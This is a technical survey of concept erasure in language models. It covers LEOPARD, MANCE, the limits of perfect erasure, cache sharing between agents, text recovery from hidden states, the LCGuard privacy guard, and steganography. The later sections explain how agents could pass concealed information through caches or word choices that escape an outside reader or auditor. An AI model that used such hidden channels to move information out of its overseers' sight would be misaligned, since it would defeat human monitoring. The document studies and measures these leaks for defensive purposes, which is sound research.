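Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, restrict the eraser to an orthogonal projection that keeps $r$ dimensions. Their method, LEOPARD, writes the projection as $P=UU^{\mathsf T}$, where the $r$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length 1. It trains $U$ to make the projected representations of the groups as similar as possible in their entire distribution, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

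$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from one group, and $b$ and $b'$ from the other. The result is positive if members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble members of the other group. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the single-coordinate example, the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ gives about 0.15, although the two groups have the same average $x$ and the same average $x^2$.

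Obliviator and LEOPARD reduce closely related quantities, HSIC and MMD. If the concept has two values and its kernel checks whether two labels are equal, then $\mathrm{HSIC}=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$, where $p$ is the share of cases with $Z=1$. The methods differ mainly in the edits they allow. LEOPARD uses a projection, which preserves distances within the dimensions it keeps and can't be inverted. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that FaRM and KRaM train invertible functions, which can only approximately destroy information.

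A lower rank $r$ makes the concept harder to recover but also discards more other information, and no single value suits every dataset. LEOPARD on its own tends to leave a strong linear signal, because a small overall discrepancy can still include a difference in averages. The cascaded version therefore first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, which removes one dimension for a two-valued concept, and then trains LEOPARD on the rest.

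The table shows the percentage accuracy of newly trained neural networks. The cascaded version kept 125 dimensions for GloVe, 150 of BERT's 768 for the biographies, and 15 for the tweets.

| | GloVe: gender | Biographies: gender | Biographies: profession | Tweets: race | Tweets: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100.0 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
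| KRaM | 53.7 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 51.8 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| Random guess | 50.0 | 53.5 | – | 50.0 | – |

For the biographies, LEOPARD kept about 10 points more profession accuracy than FaRM while hiding gender slightly better. Reducing the rank from 150 to 50 lowered gender accuracy by another 1.8 points but profession accuracy by 11.4. For the tweets, LEOPARD hid the protected attribute less well and kept less task accuracy than both baselines. Saillenfest and Lemberger see this as a limit of linear projections, which may have to delete a large subspace to remove a nonlinearly encoded concept.

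### How much can survive perfect erasure

Both methods search for independence numerically. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information could survive if such a search succeeded completely. Suppose the eraser has access to $X$ but not to the concept label, and that its output $X'$ is independent of $Z$. The chain rule then gives

$$I(X;X')=I(X,Z;X')=I(Z;X')+I(X;X'\mid Z)=I(X;X'\mid Z)\le H(X\mid Z).$$

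The first equality holds because $Z$ can affect $X'$ only through $X$, and the third because $I(Z;X')=0$. $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the concept is known. The paper also assumes that no representation occurs in more than one group, so $X$ determines $Z$ and $H(X\mid Z)=H(X)-H(Z)$. Perfect erasure of a balanced two-valued concept therefore removes at least 1 bit of information from the representation.

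Suppose four representations are equally likely, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for women and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for men. An eraser that maps $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $a$, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to $b$, makes the output independent of gender. It keeps 1 of the original 2 bits, which is the most the limit allows.

A deterministic eraser reaches the limit only if it never merges two representations from the same group. This requires the groups to have the same number of representations, with the same set of probabilities. If the probabilities are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ for women but $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$ for men, no deterministic eraser reaches the limit. The paper's method then picks a common output distribution and maps each group to it with the randomised mapping that preserves the most information.

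The paper concludes that the limit is out of reach when the groups' probabilities differ. This is too strong, because a random eraser with one more output value can reach it in this very example:

| Representation | Probability within its group | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (woman) | 1/2 | always $a$ |
| $x_2$ (woman) | 1/2 | $b$ or $c$, equally often |
| $x_3$ (man) | 3/4 | $a$ two times in three, otherwise $b$ |
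| $x_4$ (man) | 1/4 | always $c$ |

In both groups, the output is $a$ half the time and $b$ and $c$ a quarter of the time each, so it is independent of gender. Anyone who knows the gender can work out the original representation from the output. If the groups are equally large, the eraser therefore keeps the full $H(X\mid Z)$, about 0.91 bits. Using either group's own distribution as the common output distribution, as the paper often does, would keep at most 0.66 bits.

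The derivation of these erasers also assumes a finite set of possible representations with known probabilities. This is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors. But a language model's hidden states depend on the whole preceding text, and a mapping defined point by point does not define an output for a vector outside the original set. For real embeddings, the study had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee no longer applied exactly. Its eraser still leaked less about gender in GloVe, and about religion in embeddings of online comments, than INLP, LEACE, FaRM and KRaM did.

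### The price of keeping an overlapping feature

Information limits do not take into account whether an existing receiver can still use what survives. Linear erasers also pay for deleting one direction, $v$, while keeping a similar one, $u$, exactly. *Hidden not Deleted* proves the lower bound on stretching given earlier by splitting $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part along a perpendicular direction $s$. All three vectors have length 1, and $\rho$ is again the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$:

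$$u=\rho v+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s.$$

If a linear map $P$ satisfies $Pv=0$ and $Pu=u$, then $u=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Ps$. So $P$ stretches the unit vector $s$ to length $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is about 2.3 at $\rho=0.9$. For instance, with $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(0.9,\,0.436)$, the map must send $(0,1)$ to about $(2.06,\,1)$. It amplifies any noise along $s$ by the same factor.

An eraser can avoid the amplification if it preserves $u$ only approximately. At $\rho=0.9$, a map that deletes $v$ completely and never lengthens a vector must change $u$ by at least 56% of its length. If $u$ and $v$ point in the same or exactly opposite directions, no linear map can delete one and keep the other.

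The stretching mainly benefits a frozen receiver, which was trained on $u$ at its original size. In the two-dimensional example, projecting out $v$ without stretching shrinks $u$ to 0.436 but leaves noise along $s$ unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same as with the stretching map. A retrained receiver could rescale the result itself. The same distinction between frozen and retrained receivers separated SPLINCE from LEACE.

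*Hidden not Deleted* measured how erasing one feature affects another in 30 small autoencoders whose encoders gave the two features exactly opposite directions. LEACE reduced the AUROC for one feature from 0.853 to 0.502 but raised the average squared error on the other from 0.0203 to 0.0440. A nonlinear eraser could instead keep positive values along the shared axis and set negative ones to zero, which separates the features when only one is present. When both are present, the hidden state contains only their difference. A first feature of 0.3 on its own then looks the same as a first feature of 0.6 with a second of 0.3, so no eraser or receiver can distinguish these cases using only the two features' contribution.

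### Which attackers failed

Neither Obliviator nor LEOPARD has a proof that training makes the edited vectors independent of the concept. The evidence is that certain classifiers, trained from scratch on those vectors, could not recover the concept.

Akbari and colleagues found a case where testing only with neural-network attackers would have wrongly suggested that gender had been erased. After they tried to erase it with a single four-layer network, neural-network attackers performed at chance, but a support vector machine, a kernel classifier, was still right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the dimension of the edited vectors, the neural networks became about as accurate as the support vector machine, so the gender information had survived and the first networks had failed to learn how to extract it.

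For their main results, Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy from ten attackers: three training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers, and support vector machines with seven settings. They also tried five-layer networks and random forests, which did no better. Saillenfest and Lemberger used only standard neural networks. In their test, KRaM reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's representations of biographies to within 3 points of chance, whereas Akbari and colleagues found that none of the earlier methods came closer than 8 points. The two teams used different implementations, so stronger attackers may explain only part of the difference.

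The ranking of erasers also changes with the attacker and with how much damage to another task is allowed. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) compared erasers at fixed limits on that damage. Its own eraser trains a neural network to detect the concept and moves each vector in the direction that most weakens the detection, but only along directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary. It retrains the detector every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ.

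Across 13 language models and three concepts, LEACE left new neural-network attackers about 18 points above chance. Obliviator left them 4.3 points above chance when the other task could lose at most 1 point of accuracy, and 2.7 when it could lose up to 10. MANCE++ left them 1.6 and 0.0 points above chance under the same limits, though the 1.6 covers only the 33 of 39 cases in which MANCE++ stayed within the 1-point limit. When the other task could lose up to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced attackers to chance on gender in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none.

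This test favours MANCE++ in one respect, because its eraser trains against neural networks and the attacker is also a neural network. A support vector machine might find information that both miss. For each iterative eraser, Avitan and colleagues also selected the step with the test score closest to chance, which makes the remaining leakage look smaller. They describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees. The same question about retrained attackers applies to adversarial training on the caches that models share, which the next section covers.

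All of these attackers read the edited vector directly. The experiments did not pass it to the sender's later layers. Obliviator's output cannot always be passed to those layers, because it can have a different number of dimensions from the vector it replaces.

### What independence does not prevent

Even if an eraser removes all gender information at the candidate's name, attention can still retrieve it from "she". Perfectly erasing gender at each position separately can also fail. One vector could contain a random bit, and another could contain the XOR of that bit and gender. Each vector would be independent of gender, but a later layer that reads both could recover it. The eraser therefore has to treat everything the receiver can read as a single representation.

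The receiver may also already hold the key, in the form of side information. In the example with four equally likely representations, let $x_1$ and $x_3$ belong to candidates with a degree, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to candidates without one. The eraser described there outputs $a$ for a degree and $b$ for none. A different eraser could map $x_1$ and $x_4$ to $a$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ to $b$. Its output is also independent of gender and keeps 1 bit, so it reaches the same limit. But if the receiver knows from another document whether the candidate has a degree, the second eraser's output reveals gender with certainty, while the first eraser's output adds nothing. To prevent this, an engineer would have to make the output independent of gender for each possible value of the receiver's side information, which requires knowing what that side information is.

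## When models pass internal states to each other

Language models that work together on a task usually exchange text. For example, one model might write a plan that a second model reads and carries out. In some newer systems, a model, or agent, passes its internal state to the next one instead, which researchers call latent communication. This matters for erasure because a concept that survives in the sender's representation, even if it is encoded nonlinearly, can reach the receiver without affecting any words.

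*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares the capacity of one token, at most about 15 to 17 bits, with that of a single hidden state, more than 40,000 bits. The larger figure is storage capacity, and a state computed from a CV still can't contain more information about the candidate than the CV does.

### What the receiver gets

Systems differ in what they send. According to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), AC sends the hidden state of the sender's last token, Interlat sends a sequence of last-layer hidden states, and LatentMAS sends the KV cache of every layer. The KV cache holds a key and a value for each position at each layer. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is the content they receive from it. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) explains that a model generating text can access the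 earlier text only through this cache, so another model given the cache can continue from the same point.

Copies of one model can pass internal states to each other directly, since they share all their weights. In LatentMAS, the receiver puts the sender's cache in front of its own at every layer. This requires no extra training (*KVMARK*, 2026).

An eraser that edits only one layer leaves the information in a full cache, because the keys and values from earlier layers are unchanged. The first layer's cache is especially revealing because attention has not yet mixed information from different positions, so each key and value depends only on the token and its position. A receiver with the same weights can compute them for every token in the vocabulary and look for the match. It could therefore read "she" from the first layer's cache even if an eraser had thoroughly removed gender at layer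 16, though this is inferred from the architecture rather than from an experiment.

To prevent the receiver from reconstructing the erased information, the eraser would have to edit the state before every layer or edit the key-value cache itself. Even if every hidden state were linearly guarded, the keys and values might not be, because each layer computes them from a normalised copy of the state, and normalisation is nonlinear.

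### Translating between different models

Two different models may have different numbers of layers, different key sizes and different ways of marking position. Even when the shapes match, the models have learned different representations. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a translator. It pairs each receiver layer with the sender layer at the same relative depth and removes the sender's position marking from the keys. It then passes each group of keys and values through a separate small network and adds the receiver's position marking.

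The translator first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to help the receiver answer correctly. When the receiver wasn't given the task, translated caches beat both text messages and an earlier translator, C2C, in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. Chen and colleagues did not test erasure. If they had given the translator erased caches and kept the receiver's unedited cache as the target, the translator would have learned in the first stage to restore the erased concept from any nonlinear encoding that remained.

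They also measured how much of the cache a receiver needs, using Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver. When the receiver could see the maths problems, it solved 88.3% of them with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups, and 91.7% with all 288. Without the problems, its accuracy remained low even with 150 groups. A receiver that has the input as side information can therefore do well with a cache that conveys very little.

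The same caution applies to *Think Before You Speak* (2026), which merges the caches of different models without training or translation, by taking a weighted average of caches with the same shape. Both models have read the prompt, so the result does not show that either could work from the other's cache alone.

### Why different texts give different states

A system that sends hidden states from only one late layer does not expose the first layer's cache. The text can still be recoverable, because different texts almost surely produce different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this property, called injectivity, in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

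The result is surprising because parts of a transformer do discard information. Normalisation, for instance, can give the same output for a vector and for that vector multiplied by two. But a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible inputs, and their states lie in a continuous space, so different inputs can still have different states.

The proof takes two texts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the distance between their states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

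$$D(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the final hidden state at the last token. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To exclude the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two texts. If they differ at an early position, for example, an attention head can attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token into the last state.

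With a single weight $\theta$, $D$ might be $(\theta^2-2)^2$. The two texts then collide only at $\theta=\pm\sqrt2$, and a random draw from a bell curve has probability zero of hitting either value. The probability of a collision is also zero with millions of weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Since there are finitely many pairs of texts, the probability that any pair collides is zero too.

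The probability of a collision remains zero after any fixed number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent is a smooth map on the weights that is locally invertible except on a set of zero volume, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into the zero-volume set of weights that cause collisions.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which gives a slightly different model, produced no collisions either. Von Strauss (*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, 2025)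 did find a small number of collisions after rounding the hidden states themselves to 4 bits, which can merge neighbouring vectors.

### Recovering the exact text

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token, runs each through the model and keeps the one whose state matches the observed state. It then does the same for each later token, keeping the recovered tokens in place. For a text of $T$ tokens, the number of trials is at most $T$ times the vocabulary size, and gradients usually guide the search to the right token much sooner.

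SIPIT recovered every token of 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. In tests on 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT also recovered all the 10-token texts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

The algorithm needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. A receiver that is a copy of the sender already has the weights. In principle, the state at the last position is enough to identify the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the text from it to future work.

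Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied how hard recovery is with a different search. They adjusted a continuous input vector until the model's state matched the target, and then looked for the nearest real tokens, rather than testing real tokens at each step. On 10-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, the search recovered 66.9% of texts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%. In a direct comparison, SIPIT was 27 to 47 times faster and recovered all 100 texts, so the failures came from the search, not from missing information.

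Most errors involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose input vectors lie close to many others. Names, numbers and technical terms, which are often what a redactor wants to hide, were almost always correct. An attacker can also tell when recovery has worked, because the correct text reproduces the observed states almost perfectly. By the end of a text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for failed ones.

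Predictable text can make an attack look stronger than it is. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), an inversion attack on GPT-2's sixth layer recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, but only 64.94% of tokens in code and 63.25% in Wikipedia text. A simple baseline scored between 2.64% and 20.31% across the datasets, so most of the recovered text came from the hidden states. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, also reconstructed inputs from intermediate activations after adding noise to them or making them sparse.

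### What linear erasure does to recovery

Neither the SIPIT paper nor Słowikowski and Majewski's paper tests linearly erased states, so we have to infer how erasure affects recovery. For a two-valued concept, LEACE moves every vector parallel to $\delta$, the difference between the group averages. Two texts therefore end up at the same vector only if their original states differed by an exact multiple of $\delta$. In 4,096 dimensions, this would be very unlikely for a direction unrelated to the texts.

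The injectivity proof should extend to this case. Deleting a fixed direction leaves the map real-analytic, so the proof again needs only one choice of weights for which the two states differ along some other direction. A receiver that knows the eraser can apply it to each candidate token's state before comparing, and SIPIT should still find the text. Without the eraser, SIPIT might fail, because its guarantee holds only for changes smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, and an erasure can move a vector further than that.

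Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, measured how much separation between texts survives a much more drastic edit, a projection that kept only $k$ of $d$ dimensions. The distances between neighbouring texts shrank to roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$ of their original size, so keeping 128 of 4,096 dimensions would leave about 18%. Deleting a few dimensions should therefore barely reduce the separation between typical texts. In Mistral 7B, deleting the 128 directions to which predictions were most sensitive also changed the next-token probabilities very little, although it did more damage in GPT-2 models.

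A direction fitted to a concept needs its own check because it is not generic. The eraser computes $\delta$ from the differences that the concept creates. Fitting LEACE to only two texts, "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse", makes $\delta$ exactly the difference between their states, and LEACE moves both to their average. With thousands of texts, $\delta$ is an average difference, and erasure makes the states of a "he"/"she" pair coincide only if they differ exactly along $\delta$. An experimenter can test this by erasing the concept from the states of many pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, then comparing the remaining distances with the rounding error. Even if the "he" and "she" states coincided, SIPIT might still recover the rest of the text, which could reveal gender in other ways.

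If the text determines a concept, a nonlinear eraser that aims to make representations fully independent of that concept can't keep the map from texts to representations one-to-one. It must map some texts to the same representation or add randomness.

### Training a guard for shared caches

Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, tried to protect the cache itself. Each agent in their system has a task input and a private input, such as a retrieved document, and sends its cache to other agents through a trained transformation. They count a cache as unsafe if a decoder can reconstruct the private input from it. Let $L_{\text{rec}}$ be the decoder's average penalty, $-\log p(s\mid M)$, for predicting the private input $s$ from the messages $M$. Let $L_{\text{prior}}$ be the lowest possible penalty without messages. Leakage is the share of the initial uncertainty that the messages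 remove:

$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{prior}}-L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{prior}}}.$$

The numerator is the usable information for that decoder, measured against a no-message baseline. The attacker has only the caches, but a real receiving agent also has its own task input and possibly other documents.

Training alternates between two steps. The decoder learns to reduce $L_{\text{rec}}$, and then the transformations learn to raise it while keeping the task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ low. In one formula, with a sum over agents $i$, the game is

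$$\min_{\text{transformations}}\ \max_{\text{decoders}}\ \Big[L_{\text{task}}-\beta\sum_i L_{\text{rec}}^{(i)}\Big],$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on privacy. (This follows the training algorithm. The paper's displayed objective has a plus sign before $\beta$, which would reward leakage.)

Asif and colleagues tested Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 14B), Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA (3B and 8B) on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens tests whether agents respect the privacy expected in a given context, AgentLeak tests for leaks through internal channels, and MAGPIE uses tasks in which agents need private information to succeed. The agents were arranged in a chain, a hierarchy or a more general network. The attack success rate is the share of reconstructions that a separate language model judged to match the private input in meaning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on PrivacyLens, with four agents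 in a chain.

| Method | Attack success | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected cache | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| PrivAct (trains agents to keep their outputs private) | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| ADAPT (adds noise to the cache) | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, each link separately | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, whole system | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

LCGuard cut attack success by three quarters but moderately reduced helpfulness. PrivAct reduced the benchmark's own leak rate from 0.580 to 0.180, yet attackers reading the caches did almost as well as before. An audit of an agent's outputs can therefore miss nearly all the private information the agent passes on internally.

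When each link is guarded separately, the transformation is trained against a decoder that sees only one message. But two messages that seem harmless on their own can reveal the secret together. For example, one might reveal a patient's hospital ward and another the patient's date of birth. The system-wide version trains against a decoder that sees all the messages, so it penalises such combinations.

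The comparison between the two versions is confounded because Asif and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 for separate links and 0.5 for the whole system. In their test of different settings, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.5 was enough to lower attack success from 0.320 to 0.270, about as much as the gap in the table. It also lowered helpfulness from 0.730 to 0.700, but the whole-system version was more helpful than the separate one. The difference in $\beta$ can therefore explain the whole-system version's better privacy but not its better helpfulness.

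### Whether the guard would stop a new attacker

The early adversarial erasers often failed against newly trained classifiers, and LCGuard might too. A convincing test would freeze the finished transformations and train a new decoder against them. Asif and colleagues tested their decoders on held-out data but do not report this test.

The LCGuard researchers varied the decoder's size, with $\beta$ at 0.25. Attack success rose from 0.285 with a small feed-forward network to 0.320 with a two-layer transformer and 0.365 with a four-layer one, which suggests that a stronger attacker could recover more. They state that LCGuard offers no formal privacy guarantee.

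The design of the transformation gives another reason for doubt. It adds a correction to each key and value, computed by a small network with a bottleneck a quarter as wide as the key. Asif and colleagues argue that the bottleneck limits how much private detail gets through. But it limits only the correction, and the original key is still part of the sum. In suitable coordinates, the correction can change at most a quarter of the dimensions, and the rest arrive unchanged. A receiver that knows the transformation's weights could isolate those dimensions and read them directly. The transformation also acts only on the final layer's keys and values, so if a system shares the caches of earlier layers too, as LatentMAS does, those remain unprotected.

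Bell's experiments show that testing with a weak attacker can make a defence look much stronger than it is. One defence added noise to Mistral 7B's hidden states, mainly in directions that distinguish texts but barely affect predictions. An attacker that picked the text whose hidden state was nearest to the noisy one succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% against other noise defences that disturbed predictions equally. Against the same defence, an attacker that knew the pattern of the noise and gave those directions less weight succeeded every time.

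### Testing whether a receiver uses the cache

If a decoder can recover information from a shared cache, the cache contains that information, but the receiving agent may not use it. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiver uses the content by keeping the receiver and its question fixed and replacing the sender's cache with one from another example. Comparing the two results isolates the effect of the specific content, because the replacement is also a normal cache. They also tried caches filled with zeros and random caches with the same average and spread.

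In one set of tests, the sender saw four invented facts linking made-up names to code words, and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given code word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a sender that had seen irrelevant facts, it scored 23–25%, about what guessing would give. With another example's cache, it scored only about 11%, because it tended to follow that example's facts. About 64% of its answers were the ones those facts implied.

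The results were very different on standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. On grade-school maths, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Comparing the right cache only with a zeroed one would have suggested that the sender's content mattered, when the receiver mostly benefited from having any normal cache.

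Cheng and colleagues ran the test with invented facts on two other systems. KVComm, which shares only some layers, reached about 32% accuracy with the right cache, compared with about 23% with the wrong one. C2C did not detectably transfer the facts, possibly because its designers trained it for models that read the same input.

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) found that the receiver's accuracy also depends on the message's content in diffusion language models, which revise a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing it word by word. Two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiving agent answered correctly 72.6% of the time without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question.

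The same method could test an eraser. An experimenter would take two CVs that are identical except that one uses "he" and the other "she", erase gender from both caches, and give each cache to the same receiver. If the receiver's prediction of the candidate's gender changed with the cache, gender information had survived the erasure in a form the receiver could use. The cache might still contain gender information even if the prediction stayed the same. Swapping caches also made no difference on the maths problems, although the same kind of cache had conveyed the invented facts perfectly when the receiver needed them.

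## What a sender's choice of words can carry

A model that sends text transmits far fewer bits than one that sends hidden states, but its text still depends on its own hidden states. For each token it writes, a language model's output layer scores every token in the vocabulary with a weighted sum of the entries in the final hidden state. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, from which the model draws the next token. If an eraser removes gender at a middle layer and a later layer recovers it, gender can still shift these probabilities.

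The words can depend on gender even if the eraser edits the final state. Suppose a model that summarises CVs has to choose between "managed" and "ran", and let $s$ be the score of "managed" minus the score of "ran". The model writes "managed" with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For men's CVs $s$ is always 1, and for women's it is $-1$ half the time and 3 the other half. The average is 1 for both groups, so LEACE leaves $s$ unchanged. The model still writes "managed" for 73% of the men and 61% of the women, because softmax is not linear.

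Earlier papers had argued that a language model's output layer cannot recover a linearly erased concept because it is linear. In "Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications", Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that this argument overlooks the nonlinear softmax. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a choice between two options cannot leak the concept. The theorem assumes that the model always picks the higher-scoring option, and that the eraser defeats every reader that makes one straight cut and assigns a fixed confidence to each side. LEACE does not ensure the second condition. In the example, a cut at $s=0$ identifies the gender 75% of the time. Real vocabularies also offer far more than two options, and the four-cluster example showed that a choice among four can reveal the concept completely.

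### How small tilts add up

A single word usually reveals very little. Suppose half the candidates are women, and gender moves the probability of "managed" from 45% for men to 55% for women. Over all candidates the word is a fair coin flip, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the gender reduces this to $H(0.45)$, where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, so

$$I(Z;M)=1-H(0.45)\approx 1-0.993=0.007\ \text{bits}.$$

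A reader who guesses "woman" at every "managed" is right 55% of the time.

Now suppose the text contains 100 independent choices with the same tilt, and the reader knows which word in each pair women use more often. A woman's text has 55 of these words on average and a man's has 45, with a standard deviation of about 5. The midpoint is one standard deviation from either average, so a reader who guesses "woman" when the count is above 50 and "man" when it is below is right about 84% of the time. With 400 choices, the averages are 220 and 180 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the midpoint is two standard deviations away and accuracy rises to about 98%. In general, if the tilt is $\varepsilon$ on either side of one half, accuracy after $n$ choices is about $\Phi(2\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, so a reader needs four times as many choices to reach the same accuracy when the tilt is halved.

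A summary of a few sentences might contain a dozen such choices, which would give an accuracy of about 64%. Real choices are also not independent, since a writer who has used "managed" once may be more likely to use it again. If any two choices in a text had a correlation of 0.05 beyond what gender explains, accuracy would be about 66% after 100 choices and would not rise much above 67% with more text.

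The reader must also have learned which group the sender uses each word for more often. Otherwise, a word that appears half the time overall reveals nothing. The classifier in the German CV experiment learned this from labelled examples. A copy of the sender may not need labels, because in principle it can use its own weights to compare how probable the text is given a woman's CV and given an otherwise identical man's CV.

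Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters's experiment gives an idea of how much a model's word choices can still tilt after erasure. In Llama 3 8B, one unit of male stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 before LEACE was applied and by 0.88 afterward. For two professions one unit apart, placed evenly around 50%, the probabilities of "he" were 33% and 67% before erasure and 52% and 48% after it. If 0.88 is exact, a reader would need about 1,000 independent pronoun choices after erasure to tell the professions apart 84% of the time. That is reassuring about this pronoun choice, but it doesn't establish how much the model's other word choices still tilt.

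### When another model rewrites the text

Paraphrasing a summary of a candidate changes its wording but keeps its content. It can therefore weaken a trace left by the choice between "managed" and "ran", but not one left by the choice of which achievements to mention.

Models in a chain routinely rewrite each other's text. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) studied a chain in which one model neutrally reports a political claim, a second assesses the report, and a third rates how true the claim is from the assessment alone. Fernandez converted the texts at each stage into embeddings, averaged the embeddings of texts with the same correct rating, and measured the distance between the averages. The report left this distance unchanged, but the assessment reduced it by 10.3%. In samples of 50 texts each, the assessment also reduced it by 28.2% for film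 reviews and 9.1% for emergency-room complaints.

The assessor's effect on the distance depended on its instructions. On 500 claims, an assessor told to look for problems reduced the distance from 0.142 to 0.118, while one told to look for signs of credibility increased it to 0.205. A rewriting step therefore can't be relied on to blur a concept. The measure also compares only averages, so, like a linear probe, it can miss differences that leave the averages unchanged. None of these texts came from a sender with an erased concept.

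### Traces, learned codes and steganography

The German CVs contained an unintended trace of gender. The model was not rewarded for revealing it, and no receiver was set up to use it. The number sequences that pass on traits between models, covered in the next section, are also unintended traces. A learned code can arise when training rewards the sender for what a receiver achieves with its text, because training then reinforces any wording that helps the receiver, whether or not it makes sense to anyone else. In deliberate steganography, the sender tries to hide a message for a receiver that can decode it.

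After an ordinary erasure, the engineer only needs to worry about unintended traces of the concept. But if the sender and receiver then train together on a task where the concept is useful, training rewards turning a weak trace into a code. Similarly, the nonlinear code in Fel and colleagues' small network grew stronger when training continued after the erasure.

The classical definition of secure steganography, which Christian Cachin formalised, concerns whether an observer can detect that a message is present. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of ordinary texts and $P_S$ the distribution of texts that hide a message. The scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if

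$$D(P_C\,\Vert\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\log\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}\le\varepsilon.$$

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no statistical test can tell the texts apart.

Even the single choice between "managed" and "ran" can meet this standard. If ordinary summaries use "managed" half the time, the tilted sender does too, averaged over men and women. The relative entropy for one word is then zero, so the word looks ordinary, but it still gives 0.007 bits about the concept to a reader who knows the tilt.

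Anwar and colleagues object that the classical definition cannot be applied to a language model's written reasoning, because nobody has a reference sample of ordinary reasoning. To collect one, an auditor would already have to know which texts hide something. Their alternative compares what two readers can do with the text. For a reader $r$, let $U_r(Z\mid K)$ be the best average score, such as accuracy, that it can reach on a question $Z$ from its other inputs $K$. The reader's gain from the message is

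$$G_r=U_r(Z\mid K,M)-U_r(Z\mid K),$$

which is usable information with a score in place of the logarithmic penalty. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus that of an equally able outside reader who does not know the code:

$$\Delta=G_{\text{receiver}}-G_{\text{outside}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{G_{\text{receiver}}}=1-\frac{G_{\text{outside}}}{G_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

The normalised gap $\tilde\Delta$ is 0 if both readers gain equally and 1 if only the receiver gains.

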